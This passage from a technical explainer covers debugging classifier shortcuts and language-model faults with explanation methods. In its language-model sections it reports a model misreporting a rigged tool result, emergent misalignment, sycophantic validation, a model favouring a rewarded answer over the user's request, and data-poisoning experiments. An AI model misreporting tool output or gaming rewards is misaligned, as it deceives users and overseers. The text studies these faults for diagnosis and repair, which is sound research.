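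The tag was already known, so SpRAy only rediscovered it. A fault in the deep network is better evidence for the method, because the researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed it. SpRAy picked out a small group of aeroplane pictures whose heat maps marked the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. For a plane in flight, this added smooth blue stripes that were not in the original photographs.

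To confirm this, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways, such as cropping them, mirroring their content or filling the gap with random noise. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score, and noise lowered it most. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue padding raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network could raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky, although it did not depend mainly on the stripes to recognise aeroplanes.

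SpRAy compares maps square by square, so it works better for a tag that is always in the same corner than for an object that can appear anywhere. It can also miss a shortcut that a classifier uses in every picture of a class, because the maps would then form a single group, as they can for a sound classifier. A person still has to interpret each group, since it does not necessarily indicate a fault. Anders and colleagues nonetheless extended the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and to a set of skin-lesion images, and then altered the models to suppress the artefacts they had found.

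### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, testing at another hospital revealed the problem when AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The heat maps came later and explained a different network, which recognised the hospital. In a sample of 100 X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side had an especially strong influence.

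These maps show that information about the hospital was available almost everywhere in the image. They don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. The evidence that it exploited differences between hospitals comes from the experiment with controlled disease rates, which used sets of 20,000 patients:

| Pneumonia rate at the two training hospitals | AUC on held-out X-rays from those hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
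|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Balancing the rates closed the gap, but the original network, which had far more training data, still scored higher on the Indiana data (0.815) despite its shortcut. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all these scores are imprecise.

A network could tell perfectly whether a portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward of the same hospital. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the X-rays themselves that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A heat map is poorly suited to revealing a difference that affects every pixel.

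### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative cases came from a single American hospital's collection of more than 112,000 X-rays, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

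The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in what the labels meant did not explain it. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection, even though their positive and negative training cases came from the same region.

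The researchers then used two kinds of explanation. First, they used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Its heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the letters that show left and right, arrows drawn on the image, or the image edges. Second, they trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also changed the letters and the borders.

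To test whether the letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the letters had a significantly greater effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive cases, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These numbers come from individual images, so they show that these features can dominate a prediction but not how often they do.

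Outside testing can also miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the outside data. Patients' position differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both collections, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues recommended collecting X-rays that match the intended patients and predicting the severity of visible disease instead of a yes/no diagnosis, but they did not offer a repaired detector.

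### Band-aids, rulers and memorised molecules

In skin-cancer data, band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign, and may then miss a cancer. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for finding such artefacts and removing their influence. It starts with pictures whose explanations or internal activations look unusual, and a person decides whether these pictures share an artefact.

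The next step is to find a direction $h$ in the network's internal activations that separates pictures with band-aids from those without. Each remaining picture $x$ gets the score $h^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is its vector of activations. A person checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects any wrong labels and refits the direction. An LRP map of the score then shows where the band-aid is, and the developer can use these annotations to revise and retest the model.

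Pahde and colleagues applied this to four medical data sets, covering melanoma, gastrointestinal abnormalities, enlarged hearts and heart traces, with both real and planted artefacts. The real artefacts they located include rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays. They report reducing the models' reliance on the artefacts in all four data sets. Some artefacts are harder to isolate. A change of colour between scanners has no outline, and a model's internal direction for a suspicious colour may also capture normal variation in skin tone.

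The problem also occurs beyond images, in drug discovery. Networks predicted how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, and researchers concluded that the networks had learned how the two interact. According to *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*, control calculations and explanations later showed that the networks had largely memorised the small molecules. Similar molecules often bind to the same protein with similar strength, so memorisation predicts binding well whenever the test set resembles the training set.

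### Grouping errors by their training influences

SpRAy groups predictions by the parts of the input that influenced them. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group them by the training examples that influenced them. Their method, InfEmbed, works as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient for each test case, as for an influence function.
2. Compress it to about 100 numbers. The compression is such that multiplying a test case's numbers by those of a training example and adding up the products gives the estimated influence of one on the other.
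3. Divide the test cases into groups with similar numbers, using a standard algorithm called k-means.
4. Keep the groups with low accuracy and enough cases to matter.
5. For each of these, list the training examples that did most to raise the group's loss, and look for what they have in common.

If one considers only the network's last layer, two test cases tend to end up in the same group when this product is large:

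$$(y-p)^\top(y'-p')\times x^\top x'$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the network's internal representation of the input, with primes marking the second case. Suppose a network gives two pictures of cats a 90% probability of being dogs. Then $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9) for both, and the first factor is 1.62. The factor is −1.62 if one of these cats is paired with a dog that the network mistakes for a cat with equal confidence, and only 0.09 if it is paired with a cat that the network recognises with 95% confidence. The method therefore tends to group cases where the network makes the same mistake on inputs that it represents similarly.

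Wang and colleagues applied this method to a standard ImageNet classifier and found 25 groups containing 954 pictures in total, on which the model's accuracy was 34.9%. One group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training pictures that most harmed the model's predictions for this group all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In a classifier of news articles, nine groups contained more than 90% of all errors. One consisted of 45 business articles that the model had labelled "world", perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another seemed to contain technology articles with questionable labels.

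These are hypotheses, and the low accuracy of the groups doesn't confirm them. The method uses the correct labels to form the groups, so it would group errors of the same type even if they had different causes. To test the hypothesis about countries, a developer could change the country names in new business articles and see whether the predictions change.

### Whether the explanation was necessary

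Other methods look for weak subgroups without explaining any prediction. They typically group test cases by their internal representations and pick out groups with many errors. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with four of them on synthetic images with planted weaknesses:

| Method | What it uses to group cases | Share of weaknesses found | Share of findings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
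| InfEmbed | Influence of training examples | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| PlaneSpot | The model's last layer and its confidence | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | The model's last layer | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | Representations from CLIP, with labels and predictions | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | Features from a separate image model | 0.43 | 0.03 |

InfEmbed found slightly more failures than PlaneSpot but had about twice the rate of false findings. In a second benchmark, with 1,235 models, it beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and fault. On medical images with a planted shortcut, however, its precision among the top ten cases was only slightly higher, at 0.62 against Domino's 0.60. InfEmbed's developers ran both comparisons.

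InfEmbed's main advantage is that it lists harmful training examples. Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment in which a tag, stripes or a blur marked the training images of one class of hand X-rays, but they left the test images unmarked. Heat maps of unmarked images had given little indication of why the model failed. With InfEmbed, about 80% of the most harmful training examples for the group of test images with the worst results contained the planted signal, even when it was the blur. A table of accuracy by class would also have shown that the model failed on this class, but would not have identified those training images.

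Every method that looks for errors has the same limitation: the test data must contain them. In the real cases, this often decides which check could have worked:

| Fault | First clue | Testing on outside data | Comparing subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse pictures | Heat maps | Would probably show a drop, but not its cause | Possible once someone has noticed the tag |
| Blue borders on aeroplanes | Grouped heat maps | Likely to miss it if the same software pads the pictures | Possible only for someone who suspects the padding |
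| Hospital in pneumonia X-rays | Outside data | Showed the drop | Separate scores for each hospital reveal it |
| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Outside data | Showed half the performance disappearing, but can miss shared shortcuts | Impossible within the first collection, since each source had only one diagnosis |

The simplest check in the pneumonia study was to compare the network's scores on pooled and separate X-rays from its two training hospitals, which required no explanations or data from a third hospital. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 on those from one hospital and 0.733 on those from the other. Knowing the hospital helps to rank patients only when the test mixes hospitals, so the higher pooled score was a warning that the network might be relying on that information.

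For the COVID-19 detectors, the explanations suggested which features to edit, but simpler methods could have identified some of the same features. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged the images from each source, the letters and borders visibly differed between sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the property is a possible shortcut. This test flagged a popular public COVID-19 collection but none of three sets that medical professionals had curated. It covers only properties for which someone has built such a network.

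Explanations add most when a subgroup comparison would be misleading. Both PASCAL VOC classifiers recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, but heat maps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. For the deep network, the heat maps marked the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tended to show horses from the front, in a pose that the network recognised well, which may explain its better results on them. Editing out the hurdles would test more directly whether the network relied on them.

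### What case reports leave out

These cases show that explanations sometimes lead researchers to real faults that ordinary test scores missed. The horse tag and the blue borders are the clearest examples because heat maps gave the first clue and researchers confirmed it with edited pictures. In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the researchers already knew something was wrong.

The cases can't show how often explanations miss a fault. Suppose 100 teams inspect heat maps, and ten find a shortcut and publish their findings. The published papers would look the same whether the other 90 models were sound or many of them had shortcuts that nobody noticed. False alarms are just as hard to count, because a team that suspects a tag, removes it and sees no change has little to publish. Many of the successes come from people with a stake in the method. Wojciech Samek, for example, helped develop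 LRP and is a co-author of the papers by Bach, Lapuschkin, Anders, Pahde and their colleagues.

For a fairer estimate, researchers would need to choose a set of deployed models in advance and record every suspicion that the explanations raise. They would then test all the models, including those whose explanations looked normal, with edited inputs and outside data. Even this would give only a lower bound on the missed faults, because the tests would fail to detect some shortcuts.

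## Tracing bad outputs of language models to their causes

Researchers confirmed that a classifier relied on a copyright tag by editing the horse pictures. With language models, they can also edit the model's computation. They identify something inside the network, or some of the training examples, as the suspected cause of a bad answer, then change it and see whether the bad answers stop. Changing something inside the network takes little compute, but removing training examples means training again, so the tests that matter most for retraining take the most compute.

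### Latent attribution

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number on this list, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called sparse autoencoder features, or latents, and many match a concept that people can name. Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

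OpenAI's dictionaries typically hold about two million features, far too many to try steering with each one. The company's researchers used to compare a misbehaving model with a well-behaved relative and test the features whose activity differed most. This requires two closely related models, and the features that differ most may have nothing to do with the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead choose features by their estimated effect on the bad answers, which requires only the misbehaving model:

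1. Find prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collect one answer of each kind.
2. For each feature, estimate how much the bad answer's loss would rise if its activity on the prompt fell back to its average over many texts.
3. Subtract the same estimate for the good answer.
4. Average the differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs, and keep the 100 features with the largest averages.
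5. Steer with each of the 100 features, collect new answers, and have another model, GPT-5, grade them.

The loss is lower the more probable the model considers an answer. A feature's activity $u$ at a token measures how strongly the activations there point in the feature's direction. If $\bar u$ is its average activity, the estimate in step 2 is

$$L_{\text{reset}}-L\;\approx\;-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\,(u-\bar u)$$

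Here $L$ is the answer's loss, and $L_{\text{reset}}$ is the loss after the activity returns to its average. Computing the left side exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. The right side assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activity, so a single gradient gives the slopes for all two million features.

Suppose a feature's activity is 3 on some prompt and 0.5 on average, and each unit of activity lowers the bad answer's loss by 0.4. The estimate is −(−0.4)(3 − 0.5) = 1, so resetting the feature to its average would make the bad answer about 2.7 times less likely. If each unit raises the good answer's loss by 0.2, the estimate for the good answer is −0.5, and the difference is 1.5. A feature that favours both answers equally, perhaps because it represents the topic, has a difference of zero. A feature with only average activity also scores zero, however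 steep its gradient, because it did not contribute to the bad answer on this prompt even though it could have.

The straight-line assumption fails where the loss levels off, the same problem plain gradients have with a flat-topped function. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that integrated gradients could improve the estimate there.

### Two kinds of bad answer, one feature

One test of the method used a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information through fine-tuning, a round of further training on a smaller data set. The model had also started to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. From 35 pairs of answers, the method picked out features associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Another test, on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, used 148 pairs.

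In both cases, suppressing many of the chosen features made the misbehaving model behave better, and amplifying many of them made a separate, well-behaved model worse. Fewer of the 100 features chosen by difference in activity had such effects, and their average effect was smaller.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it in the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than amplifying any other feature they tested.

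These two figures show that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not how much of the original problem it explains. A model pushed towards incendiary rhetoric will write things that a grader marks as misaligned, whatever made the first model misbehave. The suppression results are more relevant for debugging. Suppressing many of the features had an effect, so it would be wrong to call any one of them the cause.

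The experiments also don't show what retraining would do, because steering leaves the parameters unchanged and Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't train a repaired version of either model. A developer would already know which data to remove for the health model. For the other model, the name "provocative" doesn't identify the training examples to change, and a retrained model could produce the same behaviour through other features.

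### What would refute a diagnosis

An experiment can refute a diagnosis only if the diagnosis meets the conditions in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*: a stable cause, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. Sparse autoencoder features often don't meet them. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once, or may have the intended effect on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

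Even a successful intervention can leave the cause of an output unclear. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and a particular neuron is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor" and harmless if it represents "male", but switching off the neuron would change the article in both cases. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, can distinguish the two. Pictures in which every star is in the same two corners pose the same problem, because a neuron could represent either the star or its position.

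By these standards, OpenAI's evidence is fairly good on predicted effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing graded the answers after steering and compared the changes with those from random features. The evidence is weaker on specificity, since one feature affected two seemingly unrelated behaviours. Either the feature is too broad to be a useful diagnosis, or the two faults share a cause. A sharper test would be to predict how much suppressing the feature reduces each fault on new prompts, and to check that ordinary answers stay the same.

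### Following one answer through the network

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how a model produced one answer. The nodes are the features active at each token and layer. Each link estimates how much one feature contributes to a later feature or to the output, again by multiplying a slope by an amount of activity.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported the results of software tools. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was lying.

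The attribution graph suggested a more mundane cause. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on the tests it ran on the model, two paths were competing. One led from the tool's output through an "ends in 92" feature. The other led from an "ends in 91" feature that was already active while the model processed the question, because the model had computed the sum before calling the tool. The second path was stronger. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive but did register the discrepancy afterwards.

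A developer who believed the model was lying might train it to be more honest in general, whereas the graph suggests training it to report surprising tool results. But the graph's links are estimates, and the direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines how far such estimates can be trusted. Many sparse autoencoders score every feature, keep a fixed number with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Attribution graphs are computed as if the same features will stay selected after an intervention. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph's estimate is a small fall from 3.1 to 2.9. But 2.9 is below the third score, so the second feature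 drops to zero and the third jumps from zero to 3.0.

On five public pairs of autoencoders, each pair covering adjacent layers, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Features entering or leaving the selection accounted for most of the total change. On one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores cut the error to 0.121.

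In a test of whether the language model would choose the right verb form, this correction made the graph worse at predicting the model's output. Swapping features in and out implied a bigger change in the activations than actually occurred. Some of the instability therefore comes from the autoencoder, not the language model. An autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score had much less of this problem.

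Li also trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starts. When a graph was transferred from one autoencoder to another, much of it was lost, mostly in features just below the cutoff. Two teams could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same answer. These experiments used models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for a system like Claude. Running the model again was exact, and it was also faster for the number of interventions that Li timed. This suggests using a graph to choose which features to test, then testing them directly.

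### A clue that led to training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic investigated this with a tool that turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later described the tool in full. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

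In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka at night. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model began writing in it. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

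In this case, a local explanation led to a specific, checkable claim about training data. The tool should still be used with caution, because its descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring over several tokens were also more reliable. They tested some descriptions by intervention. In one experiment, the model was told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference, which made it much more likely to give an odd number.

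Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, credits the tool with helping researchers discover the data behind the language switching. However, Anthropic's accounts of the case don't document anyone correcting the data or changing the training run as a result. The system card attributes the problem to "earlier versions" of the model, but faults can fade during training without a targeted repair. For example, an early snapshot of the same model sometimes referred to instructions from a fictional company in a published safety experiment. These references were much rarer in the final model, although Anthropic had done nothing specific to reduce them.

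In the system card, Anthropic does credit targeted training with reducing a different problem in newer models. Some earlier Claude models deferred more to a government's position when users asked about it in the local language than in English. Comparing answers in the two languages revealed this problem and was enough to define it and measure the improvement.

### Scoring the training examples

Someone found the language-switching data by guessing what to look for. Training-data attribution is meant to find such examples automatically. The classical influence function takes too much computation for large language models because it requires the inverse Hessian. Many methods leave out the inverse Hessian and compare the loss gradient of the bad output with that of each training example.

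The way a method compares gradients can change which training example it ranks highest. Suppose the bad output has the gradient (1, 0), a short training example has (3, 4), and a long one has (1, 0.1). The dot product, the simplest comparison, scores the short example 3 and the long one 1. Cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' magnitudes, scores them 0.6 and 0.995, reversing the order. In language models, short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product can favour them for reasons unrelated to their content.

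In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present representation gradient tracing, a method that doesn't use gradients of the parameters. For each example, it joins the model's activations at the end of the prompt with a list of numbers showing how the activations at the start of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. Training examples whose combined list most resembles that of the bad output get the highest scores.

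To test the new method, researchers planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones. In three models, between 98% and 100% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful. For LESS, an established method that uses the cosine similarity of parameter gradients, the figure was 43% to 56%. The new method also traced the false claim that the symbol for silver is "Na" to the planted examples containing the error, and even to the word "Na" within them.

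The planted examples caused the harm as a group. Llama 2, for instance, gave harmful answers to 100% of the test prompts after training on the mixed data and 0.53% after training on clean data. But Li and colleagues didn't remove the examples that their method ranked highest and retrain. Since the ranking was almost perfect, this would probably have worked here. Success would be less certain with real data, where harmful examples may not look so different from useful ones.

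### Removing examples and training again

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for these methods, did run removal tests. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations and trained three models on the mixture. They then removed the 30 examples that a method ranked as most unsafe and trained again. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst possible safety rating for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of dangerous requests:

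| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe examples included | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| 30 removed by similarity of activations | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| 30 removed by WildGuard, a safety classifier | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

LESS gave the lowest rate of any filter in all nine comparisons across the three models, and improved on the unfiltered data in eight. This is encouraging, but some of the numbers are hard to attribute to the removal of examples. On ToxicChat, the model trained with only some of the unsafe examples removed behaved better than one trained without any unsafe examples. On JailbreakBench, filtering by similarity of activations made the model less safe, even though this method had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly.

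Chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation. Jiao and colleagues averaged each result over five rounds of answers, which doesn't remove these differences, and they didn't run a control that removed 30 examples at random. The test sets also seem small, since the percentages fit sets of 10 or 30 prompts.

Developers often add polite refusals of dangerous requests to their training data. When Jiao and colleagues included some of these in the benchmark, LESS had trouble telling them from the unsafe examples. Its average detection score for the largest model fell from 0.627 to 0.372 (1 is perfect), while WildGuard's hardly changed. A developer using LESS to clean real data might therefore delete refusals, which could make the model less safe. The retraining tests didn't check for this because they used only data without refusals.

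The detection scores also depend on good examples of the fault being traced. Jiao and colleagues normally used unsafe answers from a labelled data set. When they used a small model's own unsafe answers instead, the LESS score on XSTest fell from 0.724 to 0.006, about what random ranking would achieve. A developer tracing a bad output will usually be working from the model's own answer.

Results were better for false facts. The researchers consistently replaced certain names in the training data, such as Microsoft with Google, and selected test questions to which the model gave the planted wrong answer in all five rounds. For each name, they removed the ten training examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained. The largest model then gave the planted answers 1.0% of the time with a method that compares gradients by cosine similarity, and 27.3% with a simple search for matching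 words. LESS did only slightly better than the word search, at 23.0%.

Some of the drop would probably have happened with any retraining, because the questions were selected for consistently producing errors. The gap between 1.0% and 27.3% is better evidence, since both methods removed the same number of examples. The gap was much narrower in the smallest model, at 12.7% against 17.9%.

### Choosing new data from failed answers

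A diagnosis can also guide what to add. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) looked for phrases that were associated with failed answers in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In a small model solving school maths problems, phrases such as "let's recheck" often preceded failure. About 7% of the model's answers contained one of these phrases, and 24% of those were correct, compared with 44% of the rest.

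Wang and Chen searched the text used to train the original model for passages containing the failure phrases. They trained the model further on 35 million tokens of these passages, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings. A matched control received the same amount of text, selected with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text gave better final results in 10 of 11 settings.

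When the extra text came before a later stage of general training, the model scored 38.2% on the maths problems with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control text and 37.4% with no extra text. The two-point advantage over the control text is about twice the standard deviation between runs. The targeted text beat no extra text by only 0.8 points, so much of its advantage over the control text in this setting came from the control text lowering the score.

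The matched control makes this test stronger than most, but the results don't confirm the diagnosis. After the extra training, the model used the failure phrases more often, and answers containing "let's recheck" were still correct only about 6% of the time. The control text also improved results after failure phrases by a similar amount. Wang and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the gain solely to repairing the states they had diagnosed.

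Repair worked better on missing skills. Before the repair, a larger model, Qwen3-4B, failed in all 56 answers that contained "the inverse of A". Afterwards, the phrase appeared in 2,219 answers, about half of them correct. The model was clearly using the phrase in many new situations, so the two figures don't cover the same problems, but succeeding at a skill it had always failed at is still a real change.

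Training on more text did not always repair the model better. Before any reinforcement learning, training on 35 million tokens raised the same model's average on eight maths and science tests from 37.5% to 40.5%, while training on a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8%.

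## Whether a diagnosis leads to a better retrained model

Wang and Chen's extra training text improved a language model, but the improvement didn't confirm why the model had failed. Researchers can test a diagnosis more strictly with image classifiers, because they can label every image that contains a shortcut and measure how a repair affects performance on images with and without it.

Suppose a network learns to recognise smiles from photographs, and 98% of the photographs of smiling people have a bold watermark while 98% of the others have a faint one. Class and watermark together divide the photographs into four groups. A network that relies only on the watermark has an ordinary accuracy of 98%, but it gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. Its average group accuracy, the mean over the four groups, is therefore 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

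### Penalising forbidden features

One repair adds a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on something it shouldn't. A simple version penalises gradients:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_i m_i\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for forbidden inputs and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hospital risk score, the slope for the portable scanner feature is 0.8, so forbidding that feature adds $0.64\lambda$ to the loss, and training then shrinks the weight on it.

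This penalty constrains the network's slopes only at the training examples. The predicted risk could jump from low to high halfway between "no portable scan" and "portable scan" but be flat at both values. The penalty would then be zero, and the network would still use the shortcut. For images, someone also has to mark the forbidden region, which is impossible when the shortcut is a colour cast that covers the whole picture.

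Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, tested two attribution penalties, including the well-known Right for the Right Reasons, on photographs in which one object predicted another. Neither substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between photographs with and without the second object. They also didn't help when one object predicted the other's absence, as when a model learns that a cat means there is no tie.

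### Removing a direction from the activations

The ClArC family (short for Class Artifact Compensation) works on the network's activations, so the shortcut doesn't need an outline. The projective version, P-ClArC, works as follows:

1. Take images of a single class and label which of them contain the shortcut.
2. Record their activations at one layer, subtract the average without the shortcut from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$.
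3. Insert a step after that layer that sets every image's position along $v$ to the average for images without the shortcut, $z$.
4. If necessary, fine-tune the later layers.

Using a single class in step 1 matters because the shortcut and the class go together in the training data, so a direction computed from both classes would mix them up. In symbols, step 3 replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a'=a-v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

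If $v=(1,0)$, $z=(1,3)$ and $a=(5,2)$, the result is (1, 2). The first number now carries no information about the shortcut, and the second is unchanged.

In real models, the directions for different features often overlap. Suppose the second number measures disease, but the shortcut's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and $z$ is (0, 0). The repair then changes the activations of an image without the shortcut from (0, 4) to (−1.92, 1.44), which removes almost two-thirds of the disease signal.

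RR-ClArC, a later variant, fine-tunes the network with the penalty $\lambda(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2$ instead of changing the activations. This is the earlier gradient penalty applied to the shortcut's direction rather than to a region of the image.

### Changing the training examples

Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, edits photographs using outlines of the objects in them. A model detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. When the researchers covered the people, the model's prediction changed 63% of the time. A heat map of one such photograph suggested that the person didn't matter, but the model missed the racket when they removed the person.

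SPIRE then adds edited copies to even out the groups. This example has 200 photographs, and the last column shows an older method that removes one of the two objects at random:

| Photographs with | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After random removal, 62% of photographs with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so a person's presence still helps predict a racket. SPIRE makes both figures 50%. It also guards against a new shortcut. Covering people with grey boxes only in racket photographs would make every grey box a sign of a racket. SPIRE covers rackets as well as people, so here a grey box does not help predict the label.

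On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Repairing the model's reliance on these pairs raised average precision on balanced data from 46.2% to 47.3% but lowered it on the original data from 64.1% to 63.7%.

The effect was much larger for a classifier that relied partly on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Retraining raised its average precision from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data but lowered it from 95.0% to 92.8% on the original data. Covering an aeroplane with a grey box doesn't turn a runway into a street, so in this case the boxes did predict the label. The researchers tested the model only on unedited photographs, so it couldn't use the boxes to score higher.

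With SPIRE, someone has to list the candidate objects. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe these steps:

1. For each image, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's answer.
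2. A teacher, such as a human expert, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger set and repeats the process if necessary.

If the generator changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, it produces an image of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, a combination missing from the training data. CFKD can therefore work even when the training data contains no examples of a group.

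Whether a diagnosis leads to a better retrained model depends heavily on the teacher and the generator. When Bender and colleagues had a teacher answer at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. On images of breast tissue, the generator they recommend raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but another lowered it to 48.4%.

### Repairs that use no explanations

Last-layer retraining, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, refits only the network's final layer, using a balanced set with equal numbers of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. The method assumes that the network has learned the valid feature but gives it too little weight.

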